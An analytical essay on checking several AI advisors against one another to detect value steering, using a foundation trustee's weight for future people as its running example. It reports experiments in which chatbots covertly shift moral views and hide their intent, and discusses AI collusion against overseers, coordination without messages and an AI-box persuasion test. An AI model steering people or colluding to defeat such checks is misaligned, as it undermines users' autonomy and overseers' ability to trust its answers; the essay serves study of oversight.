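# Using several AI advisors to check whether one of them is steering a person's values

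## What is value steering, and why ask more than one AI advisor?

Value steering happens when an AI system's own aims or biases lead it to shift a person's values in a way the person would not endorse if they understood it. The concern has grown as people have started asking chatbots whether to leave a partner, how to divide an inheritance or which causes to give money to. The answers can change what people want as well as what they know. One proposed safeguard is to put the same question to several AI systems that different developers trained separately, then compare the answers or have the systems criticise one another.

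An advisor is an AI system that answers a person's questions but does not act on the answers. The reader is the person who consults the advisors and forms a view from what they write. A value question is about what to want or how much something matters, rather than what is true or how to reach a goal already chosen.

A trustee of a charitable foundation might ask an advisor how much weight to give people not yet born, on a scale from 0 (ignore them) to 100 (count their interests as fully as those of people alive today). The trustee can in principle check the advisor's answers to related factual questions, such as how many people will be alive in 2150 or how fast the endowment can grow. But there is no agreed way to check the weight itself, even if a correct number exists, as some philosophers think. An advisor could therefore move the trustee from 30 to 70 without making an obvious error.

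### Steering, persuasion and information

The trustee's number can also move for good reasons. An advisor might inform the trustee that the foundation's charter commits it to operate for two centuries, and the trustee might raise the weight in response. Or the advisor might use honest persuasion, arguing openly that a person's date of birth matters no more than their place of birth, and the trustee might look for objections, find none that hold up and settle on 50. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals and changing people's minds only if the evidence survives their own scrutiny. A big change of view doesn't prove steering, because open argument can also have large effects. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 percent of participants completely reversed a moral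 judgment after a language model gave them a counterargument.

Suppose the advisor gets the trustee to 70 by describing only cases where short-sighted spending hurt later generations. It leaves out the objection that later generations will probably be richer, and it presents the result as a neutral overview. Every sentence might be true, but the trustee would still object after learning how the advisor chose the material.

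Value steering overlaps heavily with manipulation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Steering is the broader idea, because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* limits manipulation to deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy, while an advisor can also steer through a bias that nobody intended. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* says the field lacks a fully worked-out theory that would settle the hard cases.

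### Evidence that steering goes unnoticed

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this directly on moral views. They recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and dropped one for incomplete data, leaving 53 with an average age of about 23. Each participant read eight short scenes of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to move the rating. It pushed downwards if the first rating was above 5, upwards if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. In the other four rounds it made small talk, for instance about whether the participant preferred cats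 or dogs.

The researchers told the persuading chatbot to act as an empathetic coach with a neutral position and never to reveal which way it was steering. To make someone stricter, it raised considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties that come with a role. To make someone more lenient, it raised others, such as motives, pressure and the chance of putting things right. These are all fair points in a moral conversation, and the chatbot mostly raised them as questions, but it steered people by choosing which ones to raise.

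Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. Where it pushed for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 about two weeks later. Only 26 of the 47 people who completed the follow-up had rated any scene low enough to receive this push. Where the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average among those 47 fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings did not change significantly after small talk. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant in either direction, so it is safer to say only that the effect lasted.

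Participants found the persuading chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the influence. That seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not ask participants whether they had felt pushed.

A bigger weakness is that the study compared the chatbot's steering with small talk, not with five minutes of even-handed discussion of the scene. The chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so a balanced discussion that reminded harsh raters of excuses and lenient raters of harms might have produced some of the same pattern. Ratings also drift towards the middle by themselves. In a supplementary analysis, high ratings from the small-talk rounds held steady during the session but fell over the following two weeks, so some of the lasting move towards leniency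 may be ordinary drift. The sample was also small, and the participants were young and came from one university.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoid the midpoint problem by assigning the direction at random. They built one chatbot on deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and one on utilitarian principles, which judge acts by the overall good they do. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two chatbots. Each chatbot strengthened people's leaning toward its own principles without changing their leaning toward the other's, and both effects were still there two weeks later.

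A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect extended to politics. Talking with the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based leaning, and the analysis linked that shift to lower support for new policies on issues such as organ donation and vaccination. The chatbot had not argued about any of these issues. If this carries over to the trustee, an advisor could change how much weight the trustee gives future people through conversations that never mention them.

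The best direct evidence on whether people notice steering comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Only 22.3 percent of the chatbot group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7 percent, and the share who reported noticing bias fell to 14.6 percent.

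Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. After the researchers explained the sponsorship, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. People can still approve of a choice after learning how someone influenced it, so their later approval is a poor test of whether steering took place.

An experiment by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team is closer to the trustee's case because it involved values rather than books. Science News reported in March 2026, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that participants wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty while a biased AI offered to complete their sentences. Their views ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and this held even for people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters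 of those who received AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

All of these researchers built their chatbots to influence people. The main source on ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The study used a language model to grade each conversation for several risks, including "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI, so that its values could override the user's own. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say, while in a severe case the user systematically outsources moral judgment. Anthropic puts the severe level at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the moderate at about 1 in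 210 and the mild at about 1 in 70.

In the moderate and severe cases, users asked questions like "am I wrong?", often about a partner or relative. Claude replied with verdicts, calling people toxic or manipulative. Users seemed to accept these verdicts and rarely pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average.

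These rates measure the opportunity for steering and are little help in estimating how often it happens. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in the main sample of a user making a value judgment untrue to their own values. But their method could only catch one if the user voiced regret in the same conversation, and a person whom an advisor has steered successfully has no reason to do that. Anthropic stresses that the users sought these verdicts and that Claude was not pushing them in a particular direction. That seems right, but some people still take moral verdicts from a single advisor with very little resistance, and they would resist an advisor that did have a direction just as little.

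### Unintended and intended corruption

In a 2018 post listed on the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, the computer scientist Wei Dai distinguished two ways AI could corrupt human values.

The corruption can be unintended. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can fail badly on a picture slightly altered to fool them, and Dai suspects that human value judgments have similar weak points. These judgments may be sensible in familiar situations but more or less random in unfamiliar ones. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what a person wants most could end up searching for those weak points, and could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The trustee's question, about people who may live centuries from now, is far from familiar. Unplanned influence already occurs on a small scale. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*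 (2023), ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question.

The corruption can also be deliberate. Dai expects that in a world where many AI systems serve different owners, the owners will have a strong incentive to use their AIs to shift other people's values for their own benefit, even when those people lose more than the owners gain. For example, a company that hoped to sell century-long infrastructure projects to foundations would want trustees to choose high numbers.

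Dai argues that attack is easier than defence. The attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now holds the desired value or acts on it, which in the trustee's case means checking whether the number went up. AI systems learn well from measures like that. A defender would have to train an AI to recognise manipulation, and nobody has a clear test that separates manipulation from useful information or discussion. The instructions that Teng and colleagues wrote show how hard this is, because a defender reading one of those conversations would find a polite coach asking sensible questions. Cutting off outside influence altogether would work, but it would also stop the trustee from learning anything. Dai adds that people who feel sure of their values can block every message that might change them, while people who think they still have something to learn have to stay open.

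Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in the discussion under Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He expected that people who supervise AI systems and care about getting philosophy right would think about the risk of their values drifting. He thought a corrigible AI (one that accepts correction from its supervisors) would take care not to corrupt their values if they were cautious enough and made the concern clear to it. Deliberate corruption seemed to him to be an incentive problem that policy might address, though he said he was very unsure about that case. Dai replied that two technical approaches seemed promising: understanding philosophical reasoning well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or finding a way to undo the corruption afterwards. Shah's answer may be reasonable for a well-run AI developer, but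 it is less useful to a trustee who has no say in the advisor's training.

### Two forms of the check

Asking more than one advisor is meant to make up for the lack of a test for manipulation. The trustee can look at how a conversation differs from others on the same question, without having to decide whether any one of them was manipulative. The idea comes in two forms, which both draw on older proposals for supervising capable AI systems.

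In the simpler form, the trustee asks several separately trained advisors the same question in identical words, and none of them sees the others' answers. Suppose four advisors answer 35, 40, 38 and 85. The comparison is meant to reveal individual steering, the part of one advisor's push that the others do not share, so the trustee would start by looking at the advisor that answered 85. The gap gives the trustee a reason for suspicion that they would not have found in a single polite and sensible conversation, but it does not establish that 85 is wrong or that anyone meant to push.

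In the other form, the advisors read one another's answers and point out faults while the trustee follows the exchange. In debate, the best-known version, two advisors argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, as in the experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). The criticism is meant to show how an advisor is pushing the trustee toward an answer. For example, a rival advisor might point out that the case for 85 used only examples of short-sighted spending and left out the objection that later generations will probably be richer. The trustee could then weigh that objection and decide whether to lower the number.

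The trustee can compare four numbers without making any judgment about philosophy, and before reading any of the arguments. But criticism only works if the trustee reads the arguments and can tell which advisor's are stronger.

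## Who proposed checking AI advisors against one another, and could the advisors collude?

The idea of comparing AI advisors is older than today's chatbots. It came from researchers who expected AI systems to become far more intelligent than people and wanted to get useful answers from systems they couldn't trust. Most of them had factual or technical questions in mind and did not argue for applying their proposals to the trustee's question.

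### From oracles to debate

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, writes in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people could get trustworthy answers to questions about AI safety from a varied set of untrustworthy AI systems, provided the systems checked one another and did not cooperate. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish this idea around 1990. That recollection is the oldest trace of the idea, but a memory written down 35 years later is weak evidence of what exactly the two men discussed. Researchers at Oxford published a version before Drexler set out the idea at length in 2019.

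In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) studied what they called an oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, which is almost exactly what an advisor does. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes ways to control an oracle, including putting the same question to several slightly different oracles and preventing them from communicating. A lie would then work only if all the oracles told the same one. Armstrong thought this unlikely if the oracles were quite different, especially if they had different motives and did not know one another's. He still judged checks of this kind "probably too uncertain to rely on" and saw more promise in giving oracles safe motives to begin with.

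His reasoning works best when there is one true answer and many false ones. Suppose four oracles lie about a fact, and each picks independently from 1,000 equally tempting falsehoods. The chance that all four pick the same one is one in a billion. But on the trustee's scale, a dishonest advisor can only push up or down. If four choose a direction at random, they will all push the same way one time in eight. Their exact numbers would differ, but honest advisors might not agree on an exact number either.

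Armstrong clearly meant oracles for questions of fact. He argued that a safe oracle would be easier to build than a safe AI that acts by itself, because libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an acting AI to have their own values. They could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. That agreement would disappear if someone asked the oracle how much future people matter. Armstrong also recommended checking a random sample of an oracle's answers, using questions that people could solve themselves given enough time. The trustee's question about how much weight to give future people can't be checked this way. He did warn, though, that even an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could steer human development through the content of its answers.

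Bostrom addressed manipulation more directly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered an oracle that might "subtly manipulate us", a threat very close to value steering, and suggested using several oracles with different code to counter it. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter containing this proposal, he thought an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from the user's. His remedy has the same limit as Armstrong's, because disagreement between oracles is most informative when there is a correct answer for the honest ones to agree on.

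In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two similar copies of one model and illustrated it with a toy game about images. They intended it for proposed actions as well as questions, so it covers plans and comes closer to values than the oracle work does. They did not assume that people would be good judges. Quanta Magazine reports that Irving and Amanda Askell argued in a 2019 follow-up essay that aligning AI with human values requires a better understanding of how people act on those values. They wanted AI research to include more work on how people make decisions and judge what is true.

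Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, wanted to apply groups of oracles to AI safety problems and questions of global strategy. For example, one team of AI systems could look for ways to attack while another looked for ways to defend, and people could learn from the contest which defences would hold. His 2025 essay extends this to plans of any kind. Some AI systems compete to draft and criticise plans, others advise on the options, and people choose. A trustee making that choice would rely on the weight they already give future people. Drexler's design takes that weight as given and does not check whether the advisors have changed it.

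### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

One objection to all of these proposals is that the systems might work together to deceive the person consulting them. Drexler thinks a designer can prevent this. In his design, some systems propose answers and others look for faults, so a deception fails if even one critic reports it. In the 2019 report he listed five conditions that help collusion and paired each with an opposite that disrupts it, and the 2025 essay adds a sixth pair, about communication.

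| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion can succeed without all of them | One defector ruins it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited communication |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | One-off decisions, mostly unobserved |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

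Drexler adds that good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. For instance, a developer who wants better answers has reason to use varied systems and critics, and to give each system only the information its task requires.

In a 2022 post he described his case as an existence argument, meaning that someone could build a group of AI systems that would not collude. He does not argue that every group of AI systems is safe. He also assumes that the builder controls what information each system receives in training and in use. The trustee has much less control and can only decide which advisors to ask, what to tell them and what to do with the answers.

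Using more than four advisors would not necessarily make collusion harder. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a larger circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both can be right, because a plotter needs only part of the circle to join a coup but needs everyone who knows about it to keep it secret.

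Whether one honest advisor can break the collusion matters more than the number of advisors, and it depends largely on how the trustee handles disagreement. Suppose three colluding advisors answer 70, 71 and 72, and an honest one answers 38. The average is about 63 and the median is 70.5, both much closer to the colluders' answers than to the honest one. A trustee who investigates only the outlier will suspect the honest advisor. The honest answer breaks the collusion only if the gap leads the trustee to doubt all four advisors and examine their reasoning.

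The trustee's advisors are also less diverse than the systems Drexler has in mind, which have different knowledge and different jobs, and in some cases opposed goals. Although different companies trained the trustee's four advisors, they are all general-purpose assistants doing the same job. Another commenter noted that the most powerful language models learn from a large share of all the text ever written, so they know many of the same things. The trustee could instruct one advisor to act as a critic, but this would not change how its developer trained it.

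The simple form of the check works best at limiting communication between the advisors. If the trustee opens four separate conversations and pastes nothing from one into another, the advisors have no direct way to exchange messages. Having them criticise one another removes much of this protection, because each advisor then reads the others' text, which could carry signals that a person would not notice.

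Asking each advisor once, in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, also satisfies the condition about one-off decisions. No advisor can then see whether the others kept to a deal, or reward or punish them for it later. Holding a debate over several rounds weakens this protection, as does using an advisor that remembers earlier sessions.

The trustee can also limit what each advisor knows about its situation by not telling it that others are being consulted. This would probably protect less if the check became popular, because advisors trained on web text would learn that users often compare answers and could guess which other systems those users were likely to ask.

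### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers superintelligent AI extremely dangerous, thinks precautions like these would fail against very capable systems. He has long worried about what an AI could achieve through conversation alone. In an experiment that Armstrong describes in the companion paper, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade people to release him. They would receive $10 if they refused, but he succeeded in three of five attempts.

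He argued in a reply to Drexler's 2022 post that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to expect that people can get them to betray one another. The systems would not need to exchange messages. Each could model the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how much they would cooperate, and join in if the estimate was high enough. Separate conversations and one-off questions would then do little to protect the trustee, because each advisor could work out the same plan independently.

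The systems also wouldn't need to want the same thing to collude. Another participant illustrated this with a game in which two AIs each value control of the world at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they betray each other and people shut both down, each gets 0. If they cooperate against people and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5, so both do better by cooperating even though they are rivals. This advantage disappears if each one's gain is exactly the other's loss. A rival's victory then counts as −1, so the coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, no better than being shut down.

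The stakes for the trustee are smaller, but the advisors could collude in the same way. One advisor might favour long-term infrastructure projects that its developer sells, while another tries to make foundations depend on AI for their grant decisions. Both could gain if each stayed quiet about what the other was doing. But if one advisor aimed only to raise the trustee's number and another aimed only to lower it, no deal between them would benefit both.

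Drexler did not accept that Yudkowsky had given a relevant argument. He repeated Christiano's 2015 complaint that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions, and said that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect a formal proof. He agreed that some possible sets of superintelligences would include a defector, and that relatively weak systems might well fail to cooperate. But he doubted that weak systems could do enough to stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. This is a serious objection to Drexler's larger plan, but it applies less to the trustee, who only wants advice about a number.

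Drexler had partly anticipated the idea of cooperation without messages. In the 2019 report he argued that a system clever enough to infer that similar systems exist would also infer that very different ones exist, including some whose job is to catch it, and would therefore see that collusion was risky. Commenters on the later post offered two more reasons for an AI to stay honest. One was that people would stop using a model they caught deceiving them, and any colluder could be exposed by another that told the truth. The other was that a system asked a question without context might not know whether it was in training, where a wrong answer would lead to correction.

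These replies are much weaker for value questions, because neither the trustee nor a developer training the advisor has an agreed standard for showing that 70 is wrong. An advisor that colluded about values would therefore risk less than one that colluded about facts, unless it also misstated something that could be checked.

Neither side has settled how likely collusion is. Yudkowsky's objection gets stronger as advisors get better at predicting one another, and it is unclear how far his concession about weak systems applies to today's advisors. Drexler's answer depends on careful design, and nobody designed the trustee's four advisors as a group.

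### Are two debaters likelier to collude than a large group?

A position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's is that the risk of collusion depends mainly on how the designer sets up the group. The 2018 version of debate has most of the features Drexler associates with collusion. It uses only two debaters, they are similar copies of one model, and each reads what the other writes over several turns. One commenter thought copies were reasonably likely to collude, since a copy may have no reason to betray a system that reasons exactly as it does. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling and said that for some purposes a designer should count several copies as one source.

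Debate does have one strong safeguard, since training rewards a debater for beating its opponent. Yudkowsky conceded that if developers could build two AIs with exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason to betray the other, but he doubted that current training methods give developers nearly that much control. A model rewarded for winning debates could still end up with a different aim, which its copy would probably share.

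If so, two debaters are more likely to collude than a large group deliberately built from different systems with different jobs. Debate relies mostly on one safeguard, whereas several would have to fail before the larger group could collude. This ranking seems right to me, though it comes from reasoning about Drexler's conditions and not from measured rates of collusion.

### Pushing the same way without colluding

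Collusion requires a common aim and some coordination, but on a value question the coordination can be minimal. Armstrong assumes that lying oracles will give different answers. Someone in another online discussion of oracles asked whether they might instead agree because there is a single most profitable lie, just as honest oracles agree because there is a single truth. If four developers all hoped to sell century-long projects to foundations, their advisors could all push the trustee's number up without communicating or reasoning about one another.

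Advisors can share a bias without sharing an aim or coordinating. Suppose the people who rated draft answers during training at all four companies preferred ones that sounded generous towards future generations. The advisors might then answer around 60 when they would otherwise have answered around 40. None of them would be trying to get anything from the trustee, and there would be no plan for a defector to expose.

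Competition between developers could have a similar effect. Drexler warns elsewhere in the 2019 report that competitive pressures may favour AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting value judgments. Companies competing for that approval could all move their advisors in the same direction.

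Most of Drexler's conditions don't counter a push of this kind. Even if the trustee kept the conversations separate, asked only once and never mentioned the other advisors, all four would still answer around 60. Diversity would help only if the advisors' training differed in whatever produced the bias. Adding a fifth advisor with the same bias would only make 60 look better supported.

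## What do agreement and disagreement between advisors show about steering?

If five advisors give the trustee five different weights for future people, they can't all be right, but if they agree, they may all be right or something may have pushed them all the same way. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, helps show which of these possibilities comparing their answers can detect. It assumes that every influence on an answer adds to or subtracts from a single number.

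### A model of an advisor's answer

Suppose that advisor i gives the answer

aᵢ = v + b + sᵢ + eᵢ

Here v is the weight the trustee would settle on after good reflection, with the relevant facts, time to hear objections and nobody pushing. The shared bias, b, is the push that all the advisors have in common. Individual steering, sᵢ, is the extra push from advisor i alone. The last term, eᵢ, covers other reasons honest advisors differ, including random variation between conversations and reasonable disagreement about ethics.

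The trustee sees only the answers. Comparing two of them amounts to subtracting one from the other:

a₁ − a₂ = (s₁ − s₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Both v and b cancel when the answers are compared, because they are the same in every answer. Comparison can therefore reveal individual steering and honest difference, but it can't reveal v or the shared bias b, however many advisors the trustee adds.

Suppose honest answers follow a bell curve centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall between 30 and 50. One advisor answers 65 and four others average 40, a gap of 25. Honest advisors would also produce gaps, and the gap between one honest answer and the average of four others has a standard deviation of 10 × √1.25, or about 11.2. The observed gap is about 2.2 times that. If the trustee had already suspected this advisor, the gap would be fairly strong evidence, because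 an honest advisor would end up this far from the other four, in either direction, only about 2.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose a shared bias raises all five advisors' answers by 25. They all answer around 65, so the gap disappears. The trustee sees the same close agreement that five honest advisors would have shown around 40.

### False alarms and missed pushes

The trustee usually won't suspect a particular advisor in advance and will look at whichever answer stands out. This makes false alarms more common. With five honest advisors, there is about an 11 percent chance that at least one will be 25 points or more from the average of the others.

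The check would also miss a lot of real steering. An advisor that pushed by 10 points would typically create a gap of less than one standard deviation. Adding more honest advisors hardly helps, because it makes the average more stable but doesn't reduce how much the suspect's own answer would vary without steering. Even with 100 others, the standard deviation of the gap would still be about 10 points.

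These figures depend on the assumed spread of 10 points. For some factual questions, the spread of honest answers is close to zero. If the trustee gives five advisors the foundation's charter and asks how long it commits the foundation to operate, they should all answer "two centuries", and any other answer would stand out. But thoughtful people disagree widely about how much future people matter, so honest advisors might too. If the standard deviation of honest answers were 20, the same gap of 25 would be only 1.1 standard deviations, which is quite ordinary. The trustee can't learn the spread of honest answers from what the advisors say, because steering may already have affected their answers.

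Even a large gap doesn't show which advisor is at fault. This was true in the earlier example of three colluding advisors, and it can also be true without collusion. If the same bias pushes four advisors up to 65 and a fifth without that bias answers 40, the gap is again 25 points, or 2.2 standard deviations, but the outlier is the only advisor that isn't steering.

### Other explanations for the same answers

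Steering is only one of several things that could produce each pattern.

| What the trustee sees | Possible explanation | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| All five answer around 65 | There are good reasons for a high weight | v |
| | Similar training gave all five the same bias | b |
| | The advisors are colluding | b |
| | All five are flattering the trustee, whose wording hinted at a high number | b |
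| One answers 65, four around 40 | The one is steering upwards | sᵢ |
| | The four share a downward push that the one escaped | sᵢ |
| | The one honestly holds a different view of ethics | eᵢ |
| | The one understood the question differently, or would answer differently if asked again | eᵢ |

Some explanations for disagreement other than steering are easy to rule out. One advisor might have lowered its number to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, while the others assumed that the trustee would deal with that separately. A follow-up question would reveal the misunderstanding. Asking the same advisor again in a new conversation would show how much its answer varies by chance.

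The explanations for agreement are harder to separate. Collusion, flattery and similar training each push all the answers the same way, so the trustee can't tell them from one another, or from good reasons, by the numbers alone and needs other evidence about the advisors.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

People had a version of this problem long before AI. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when the layperson knows too little to judge the issue directly. He considered five kinds of evidence:

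- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of their expertise, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. A layperson can't judge in advance an expert's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it was right. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something that other people don't. But no later event will show the trustee whether 40 was the right weight for future people.

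In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if outsiders can't test expertise in it, either directly or through a related subject that they can test. Particle physics is not an island, because although most people can't judge a particle physicist's work, nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen considers morality one of the subjects most likely to be an island, though the paper doesn't argue for this in detail.

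On a cognitive island, people have to rely on their own judgment of a subject to choose advisors on it. Nguyen thinks that someone with moderately reliable moral judgment may choose well, while a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an advisor who makes their views worse. Nguyen calls this process a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

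The same trap makes steering harder to undo. If one advisor has already moved the trustee from 30 to 50, the trustee will judge the remaining advisors from 50, and an advisor that answers 60 may now seem wiser than one that answers 35. Consulting the advisors in a different order might have led the trustee to trust different ones.

Moral advice sometimes has results that other people can see. If someone's advice about family quarrels keeps leaving families on better terms, that is some evidence of good judgment. But the trustee's decision mostly affects people who aren't born yet, so such feedback will come far too late.

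Goldman's test about interests works best of his other tests when there is no track record. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The trustee can find out what an advisor's developer sells without knowing any philosophy. If the developer of the advisor that answered 65 also sells century-long infrastructure projects, the trustee has a reason to suspect that advisor that doesn't depend on the other answers.

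This test has two weaknesses. First, an unintended bias may have no connection to anyone's financial interests. Second, the shared bias b can also occur among human experts. Goldman warns that a bias running through a whole field is harder for outsiders to notice and makes it hard for them to tell what agreement within the field is worth.

The trustee might also be persuaded by an argument because its premises and logic seem sound. Goldman points out that a layperson who can't judge the argument itself can still learn from how the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman also considers whether an expert answers quickly and smoothly, but warns that skilled debaters can do this without knowing much. This sign is practically useless for judging AI advisors, since nearly all of them write quickly and fluently.

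An advisor's argument for a weight usually includes factual claims that the trustee can check. Suppose an advisor overstates how fast the endowment can grow, and the error favours a high weight. One such mistake might be an accident, but several that favour a high weight would be good evidence of steering, even though the trustee still couldn't tell whether the weight itself was right. Finding no errors is weaker evidence that the advisor isn't steering, because an advisor can steer by choosing which true things to mention.

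Credentials are the least useful. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement among experts, so they are only as reliable as the people who award them. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends partly on which moral theory is correct. If so, people who hold different theories could reasonably certify different advisors, and the trustee would have to choose between the theories before relying on credentials.

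*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that even on factual questions, laypeople who assess experts in Goldman's way will not reliably reach better-justified judgments. The trustee has even less evidence to work with. The tests that still apply can give reasons to distrust a particular advisor, but they can't establish that an advisor's weight is correct.

### When another advisor's agreement counts

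The remaining test is to count how many experts agree. Goldman argues that another expert's agreement adds no evidence unless it is at least partly independent of the experts already counted. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more about the subject by hearing from a thousand followers.

He supports this with probability theory. Suppose for the moment that there is a correct weight, and that the trustee thinks it is equally likely to be above or below 50. Advisor X would recommend a weight above 50 with probability 0.8 if the correct weight is above 50, and 0.4 if it is below. X recommends a weight above 50. This was twice as likely to happen if the correct weight is above 50, so the odds that it is move from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67 percent.

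Advisor Y's agreement with advisor X is evidence that X is right only to the extent that Y was more likely to agree if X was right than if X was wrong.

| Relation of Y to X | Chance Y agrees if X is right | Chance Y agrees if X is wrong | Odds after both | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4:1 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.75 | 2.4:1 | 71% |
| Agrees just as often when X is wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2:1 | 67% |

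In the last row, Y is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, meaning that Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement then adds nothing, even if Y agrees only 40 percent of the time. This can happen even if Y has never heard of X. Goldman notes that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party, and the same could be true of advisors that learned from the same books and websites.

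David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general. In Alves and Posselt's account of his argument (*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*), a forecaster's followers can be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record all repeat the forecast, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is good, even though none of them has looked at the weather data. In a related argument, Jennifer Lackey held in 2013 that a dependent opinion can still count if the person thought critically before relying on someone else, for instance by checking the other person's work or reliability.

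In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett accepts much of this but explains it differently. He thinks the important question is whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. In his main example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad might have found her unreliable and refused to copy, his agreement gives an outsider some evidence. If the outsider already knows that Chad has checked Beth's reliability and decided to copy her, his copying adds nothing, because the outsider already has the useful evidence, which is Chad's good opinion of Beth.

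Barnett also shows how much independence can matter. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six. After hearing only from Beth, an outsider should be about 83 percent confident in her answer. If Chad always copies her, his agreement should not change that confidence. If he works independently and reaches the same answer, the outsider's confidence should rise to about 96 percent, because the chance that both are right (25/36) is 25 times the chance that both are wrong (1/36).

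Another of his examples is closer to the case of separately trained advisors. In it, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by how it struts, a method that works 90 percent of the time and that nobody misapplies. Even if they all discovered the method separately and never met, their unanimous verdict is worth no more than one person's, because anyone who knows they use the same method can predict that they will agree.

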